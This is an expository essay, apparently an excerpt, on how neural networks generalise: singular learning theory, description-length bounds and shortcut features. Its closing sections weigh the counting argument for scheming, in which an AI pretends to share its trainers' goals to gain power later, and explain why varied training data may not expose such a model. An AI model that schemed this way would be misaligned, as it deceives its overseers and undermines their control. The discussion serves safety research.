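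The pattern did not hold in two tasks, modular arithmetic and separating points on a spiral. With enough data, training on these tasks sometimes found minima with smaller volumes than those from larger data sets, though volumes varied a lot between runs. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima could together fill more space than a few large ones. This is possible, but they did not count the minima. If such exceptions can always be attributed to unmeasured minima, measuring individual volumes cannot refute the volume hypothesis.

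On modular arithmetic, the volume also fell steadily during grokking, both before test accuracy rose and while it was rising. This need not contradict the estimate by Chan and colleagues that generalising solutions fill more of weight space than memorising ones, because that estimate covers all solutions of each kind, while Fan and colleagues measured the region reachable in straight lines from a single trained network. Fan and colleagues also cite evidence that networks become more compressible during grokking. If that is right, a network can implement a simple algorithm and still need precise weights, so its local volume is a poor measure of the length of its shortest description.

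### Whether the theory explains generalisation

Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error, measured as relative entropy, is about λ/n when the number of examples n is large. A learner with λ = 50 and 10,000 examples would have an expected error of about 0.005 nats per new example, however many weights it has. Some introductions to singular learning theory presented results like this as the reason neural networks generalise.

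Skalse disputed this in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He objected that the theory does not say which functions have a small λ. To show that they need not be simple, he constructed a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example is f(1) = 1. The constant function f(x) = 1 and the function f(x) = x⁴ both fit, and most people would consider the constant simpler. But the constant requires five parameters whose product is 1, while x⁴ requires only θ₁ = 1 and at least one zero factor in each of the other products. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the smallest λ and that the model is therefore biased towards complicated functions.

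His calculation needs a correction. If we measure the loss over a range of inputs, so that all five coefficients matter, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ for both functions. Both therefore have λ = 5/2, but they differ in multiplicity. A product of k parameters that must be close to 0 has multiplicity k, like the cross in the table above, while one that must be close to 1 has multiplicity 1. The total multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. By the redundancy theorem, the description of x⁴ is then shorter by 4 ln ln n, or 10.5 nats for a million examples, leaving out bounded terms. This preference is smaller than a difference in λ would eventually produce, but it is in the direction Skalse claimed.

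Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who later co-wrote the paper with Urdshals, replied that λ was meant to measure how much information it takes to refine an almost correct set of weights within a given model, not the complexity of a function in isolation. He thought the theory came close to explaining how any model with more parameters than examples can generalise, but agreed that it did not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that some introductory articles could mislead readers into thinking that the theory had explained why neural networks generalise on real data.

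Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed another claim in Skalse's essay, that the theory ignores the prior and the parameter-function map. He pointed out in a comment that λ depends on both, as well as on the true distribution. This is correct, and the polynomial example relies on it, because writing the same polynomials with different products would change the result. But it does not answer the main objection, since someone still has to find out which functions a neural network's map favours.

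Other replies gave reasons to expect simple functions to have a small λ in real networks. One concerns a ReLU network with a single input, whose output consists of straight pieces joined at bends. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the function becomes simpler and the bend between them disappears, which leaves the parameter for the bend's position free to change without affecting the function. Another reason comes from comparing networks with three and four hidden units. If three units are enough to produce the data, the fourth can be idle in several ways, which lowers λ. This argument resembles Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about narrow targets and also requires the data to come from a small network.

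Skalse accepted that a small λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but argued that this has to be established by studying the parameter-function map, and that once one assumes it, one no longer needs the rest of the theory to explain generalisation. One commenter objected, much as Shah had, that the coding theorem applies to every simple map and so cannot show why neural networks do better than polynomials. Evidence on that question has to come from direct measurements of P(f).

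They also disagreed about the limit of infinite data, in which the results on λ hold. Skalse argued that classical theory already explains generalisation in this limit, since enough data will rule out every bad function. Murfet replied that only experiments can show how much data the formulas need, and that the formulas had worked surprisingly well on small problems. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* is more cautious, warning that with finite data the errors can be very large in networks with many weights, and that the exact formulas require exactly free directions.

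When a direction is only nearly free, the theoretical value of λ can be a poor description for a finite data set. Suppose the excess loss is w₁² + 0.000001w₂² and both weights lie between −1 and 1, so w₂ can raise the loss by at most 0.000001. The theory assigns this minimum λ = 1, which is accurate with far more than a million examples, when w₂ matters. With far fewer, such as 10,000, the appropriate tolerance is much larger than 0.000001, so w₂ is effectively free and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/2. Scherlis and Belrose measure volumes over a wide range of tolerances partly for this reason.

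## What the account predicts for inputs unlike the training data

Watanabe's formula for the expected error and the PAC-Bayes bounds both assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A function that mislabels 10 per cent of inputs from that distribution will probably mislabel some of the training examples too, which counts as evidence against it. But if all the training photographs show animals outdoors, then however many there are, they contain no evidence against a function that labels every outdoor photograph of an animal correctly and every indoor one wrongly.

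Suppose two functions, f and g, agree on all outdoor photographs and give opposite labels to all indoor ones, and f has prior probability 2^-30 while g has 2^-40. Then f remains 1,024 times as probable as g whether the network is trained on ten outdoor photographs or ten million. If training draws a function from the posterior, the prior alone determines how the network will probably label an indoor photograph. Whether that label is right depends on whether the prior also suits indoor photographs.

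### A bound that allows any inputs

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives an error bound without assuming anything about where the inputs come from. He starts from Solomonoff's mixture of programs, whose total loss exceeds the unavoidable loss by at most the length of the shortest program for the true rule. If the programs have limited time and memory, the true rule may not be among them, but the mixture's total loss still exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most that program's length.

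For networks, weight settings take the place of programs. The prior is uniform over a box of possible weights, the labels are yes or no, and each network outputs a probability for each label. The learner predicts a label by averaging over all the networks according to their posterior probability, then sees the correct label and updates. We can choose any reference network w* and any tolerance ε. Over N labels, measured in bits, the expected total loss satisfies

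learner's loss ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + loss of the reference network

C(w*, ε) plays the part of program length. It is −log₂ of the share of the box whose networks behave almost like the reference network, meaning that on every possible input their probabilities differ from its probabilities by at most a factor of 2^ε. The proof takes four steps:

1. The learner's total loss is −log₂ of the probability that the networks in the box, averaged under the prior, give to all N labels together. This is the same identity that makes a Bayesian learner's prequential code as long as its code from the prior.
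2. Leave out every network that doesn't behave almost like the reference. This can only lower the average, so the loss calculated from it is at least as high as the true one.
3. Each remaining network gives every label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that the reference gives it, and so gives all N labels together at least 2^(−Nε) times.
4. Take logarithms. The share of the box gives C, the tolerance gives Nε, and what remains is the loss of the reference network.

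These steps hold however the inputs were chosen. If the almost identical networks fill a fraction 2^-1,000 of the box at a tolerance of 0.001 bits, the learner's total loss over a million photographs is at most 2,000 bits higher than the reference's, even if the last 100,000 photographs were taken indoors.

However, the bound limits only the total loss, so all 2,000 bits could fall on the indoor photographs. It also applies only to a learner that keeps updating on correct labels, whereas people often use networks with fixed weights. Suppose g is the true function in the earlier example and only f and g still fit. A learner that updates loses 10 bits on the first indoor photograph, which rules out f, and nothing afterwards, while a learner that has stopped updating loses 10 bits on every indoor photograph. The bound therefore guarantees that a learner that keeps updating will recover after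 the inputs change, with a limited total loss, but it does not guarantee good predictions from the start.

The drawback of this generality is that C requires close agreement on every input, while the volume in singular learning theory requires it only on average over the training distribution. If the reference network matches the true probabilities, every network that is close to it on all inputs is also close on average, so the stricter region cannot be larger and C cannot be the smaller of the two description lengths. Bushnaq guesses that C would tend to be smaller, which seems to be a slip. We can reduce C by excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness. We don't yet know how large C is for real networks, or whether the sampling methods used for the learning coefficient could estimate it.

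The bound also doesn't show that networks generalise like short programs. Bushnaq conjectures that a learner based on programs could match any network, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture, since a program can simulate a network. He thinks networks of an arbitrary architecture probably can't match programs in the same way, because the definition of a network in his proof also covers families of polynomials. Transformers that write out intermediate steps might, since they can simulate a general-purpose computer. But his attempts to prove this assigned programs a complexity greater than their length, because it is hard to ensure that unused weights don't interfere, whatever values they take. The theorems on random networks solved a similar problem by switching off idle units.

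### When the cheaper feature is the wrong one

The bound is useful only if some reference network with a short enough description does well on the unusual inputs. The network that gives the shortest description of the training labels may not do well on them. A standard example is a classifier that separates water birds from land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label, and it may be easier to recognise than the bird. A classifier that relies on the background will mislabel a duck on a lawn. Researchers call a feature like this background a shortcut, or a spurious feature.

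*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Tom Marty and colleagues, uses the two-part code to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut. Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the number of bits needed to encode the labels grows with the number of examples.

Suppose the background gives the right label in 95 per cent of the photographs, so each label takes about 0.29 bits to encode once the receiver knows the background. The bird's shape is right in 99 per cent, which reduces this to 0.08 bits. A third rule also memorises the watermarks of several hundred photographers and which birds each of them photographs, and needs only 0.02 bits per label. If the three rules take 100, 1,000 and 5,000 bits to describe, the totals are:

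| Photographs | Background | Shape | Shape and watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 390 | 1,080 | 5,020 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 5,200 |
| 100,000 | 29,100 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The shape rule takes 900 more bits to state than the background rule but saves 0.21 bits on each label, so it gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 4,300 photographs. At about 67,000 photographs, memorising the watermarks starts to shorten the description further. Only the shape rule works for new photographers and new backgrounds, so collecting more photographs of the same kind first helps and then does harm. A learner that has to fit every label faces much the same trade-off, because listing the 5 per cent of photographs that break the background rule also takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. If the background matched the label in every training photograph, however, the shape rule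 would never give the shorter description, no matter how many such photographs were collected.

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger version of MNIST. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units classified each digit as below 5 or not. They coloured the digits red or green and divided the images between two "environments", which paired the colours with opposite labels. In some experiments they also replaced the last column of pixels with a watermark from a list specific to the environment.

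In one experiment, the images had no watermarks and the digit's shape always gave the right label. Colour alone was right 75 per cent of the time, because 75 per cent of the images came from the same environment. In another, shape gave the right label only 85 per cent of the time, and colour was useless by itself because the environments were equally common. Colour and watermark together always gave the right label, but a network had to memorise 100 watermarks to use them.

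To estimate the description length of each rule, they shuffled all the other features in the training images and trained networks on growing amounts of this data. The estimate was the extra prequential code length while the network was still learning. They then trained new networks on the original images and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature in the test images. A large fall means the network relies on that feature.

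The networks switched features at about the predicted amounts of data. In the first experiment, they switched from colour to shape. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data and then switched to the watermarks. The first switch took less data when colour was less reliable, and the second took more data when the lists of watermarks were longer. Across all settings, the predicted and observed training set sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because they can combine two features, whereas each rule in the theory uses its own feature.

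These experiments are good evidence that the two-part code predicts which feature a network will use, but only indirect evidence about the prior set by random weights. The description lengths come from training the same kind of network with the same optimiser, so they measure how quickly it learns each feature on its own. That prior may explain why the network learns colour faster than shape, but the optimiser may contribute too. The experiments also cover only small networks and artificial images. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training on varied data could shorten the description of the shape rule, because the network would already have learned part of it.

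### The counting argument about scheming

More data can separate two rules only if they give different outputs on some training examples. AI safety researchers worry about a model that would deliberately give the same outputs in training as one that shares its trainers' goals. They call it a schemer if it pretends to share those goals in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) puts the probability of this at about 25 per cent, assuming a model somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has been through standard pre-training and feedback on long, realistic tasks.

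A fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of one argument, as Carlsmith writes in *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*. This counting argument runs as follows:

1. Many possible models would earn high reward in training.
2. Those that don't scheme need a fairly specific goal. If the trainers reward collecting gold coins, the model has to want gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself.
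3. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible, because good behaviour in training helps it to pursue the goal later.
4. Most of the models that earn high reward are therefore schemers, so without further information we should expect SGD to produce one.

Carlsmith does not fully accept the last step, because it treats SGD as if it picked uniformly among individual models. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone shows why training would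 avoid it. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled.

In reply, Nora Belrose, a co-author of the study of local volume, and Quintin Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would also predict that networks never generalise, because nearly all the functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The network generalised, even though the share of fitting functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate.

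The parody describes a learner that picks uniformly from all the functions that fit, and the experiments on random and trained networks show that this is a very poor model of a neural network. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that merely counting functions or goals gives almost no information about what training will produce. They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how the possibilities are divided. For example, a falling coin has two faces but also a continuous range of angles, and it hardly ever comes to rest on its edge. They apply the same criticism to the hazy argument and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

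### Weighing the possibilities

Evan Hubinger, who had defended a similar counting argument, replied that the parody is wrong to count functions. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others fit the points and then do something else. But many programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for extra code that has no effect. Programs for the line can therefore outnumber programs for the alternatives. The equivalent for a network is to count weight settings, or more exactly to add up P(f) over all the functions in a class. For this reason, one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described counting and simplicity as two aspects of the same thing.

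Another commenter asked why the number of functions still matters once simplicity determines their weights. Counting is enough in a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance, but not when the chances differ. The answer was to multiply the number of possibilities by the probability of each. Suppose one honest function has a prior probability of 2^-40, and 2^60 scheming functions have 2^-110 each. The scheming functions have a total probability of 2^-50, so the honest function is about 1,000 times as probable as all of them together. If each scheming function has 2^-90 instead, their total is 2^-30, which makes them about 1,000 times as probable as the honest function.

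Simpler networks show the same competition between the bias towards simple functions and the greater number of complex ones. In tanh experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the number of complex functions outweighed the bias when the weights were large, and the two effects roughly cancelled when the weights were small. Which effect is stronger depends on how steep the bias is, and nobody knows how steep it is for functions as complicated as the behaviour of an advanced AI system.

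A separate argument is that schemers are simpler, because training can give them whichever long-term goal is easiest to represent. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, thinks this advantage is very small. Any capable model has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, so the goals differ only in how many bits it takes to point to the relevant concept. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, the pointer uses one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

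That comparison makes sense if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses. But it is misleading if training samples from a prior in which each additional bit halves the probability, since a 50-bit difference then changes the probability by a factor of about 10^15, however large the model is. The same calculation applies to the extra reasoning that scheming requires, such as deciding to play along with training, which Carlsmith regards as the main consideration against schemers. If the machinery for this reasoning takes 60 more bits to describe, it outweighs the 50 bits saved by a shorter goal.

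No existing measurement can detect differences this small. Scherlis and Belrose estimated about 1.2 billion bits for a Pythia model with 31 million weights, so an error of one part in a million would be 1,200 bits. The comparison of SGD with the posterior is also too coarse, because even on an easy task the two typically agreed only to within a factor of ten.

### Evidence from the known biases of networks

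Belrose and Pope also argue that scheming is less likely because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now escape. Their argument fits the evidence that random ReLU networks rarely compute functions that are sensitive to small input changes. But language models already change their answers completely when a single word in a question changes, so the bias doesn't prevent such behaviour when training rewards it. Training would not directly reward a later betrayal, though, so the bias may still make scheming less likely.

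Carlsmith answered that success at generalising shows only that SGD favours models with some helpful property, and critics still have to show that schemers lack it. A schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so in that sense its behaviour is consistent. This is a fair reply to the parody, but it doesn't give a reason to expect schemers. Defeating the counting argument doesn't by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1 per cent, because anyone who rejects the principle of indifference needs positive evidence for a low number as much as for a high one.

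Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the system learned the intended one. The change worked because going right and looking for the coin required different actions when the coin was moved. But a schemer that recognises training would behave well in the added examples too, so more varied data would help only if it included situations that the model could not tell apart from a real chance to gain power.

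*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, describes this style of reasoning and gives the example of a superintelligent AI whose goals will land somewhere in a vast space of possibilities. Only a tiny corner of that space is compatible with human survival, so the argument is that the AI will probably land elsewhere unless there is good reason to think training selects strongly for that corner. The experiments on priors support the critics' demand for a measure over that space, but they tested how random networks label digits, small photographs and strings of seven bits. In the training that Carlsmith describes, the feedback stage starts from a pre-trained model that already represents many human concepts. The relevant prior at that stage is the distribution of behaviours close to the pre-trained model, which can differ greatly from the distribution for random weights.
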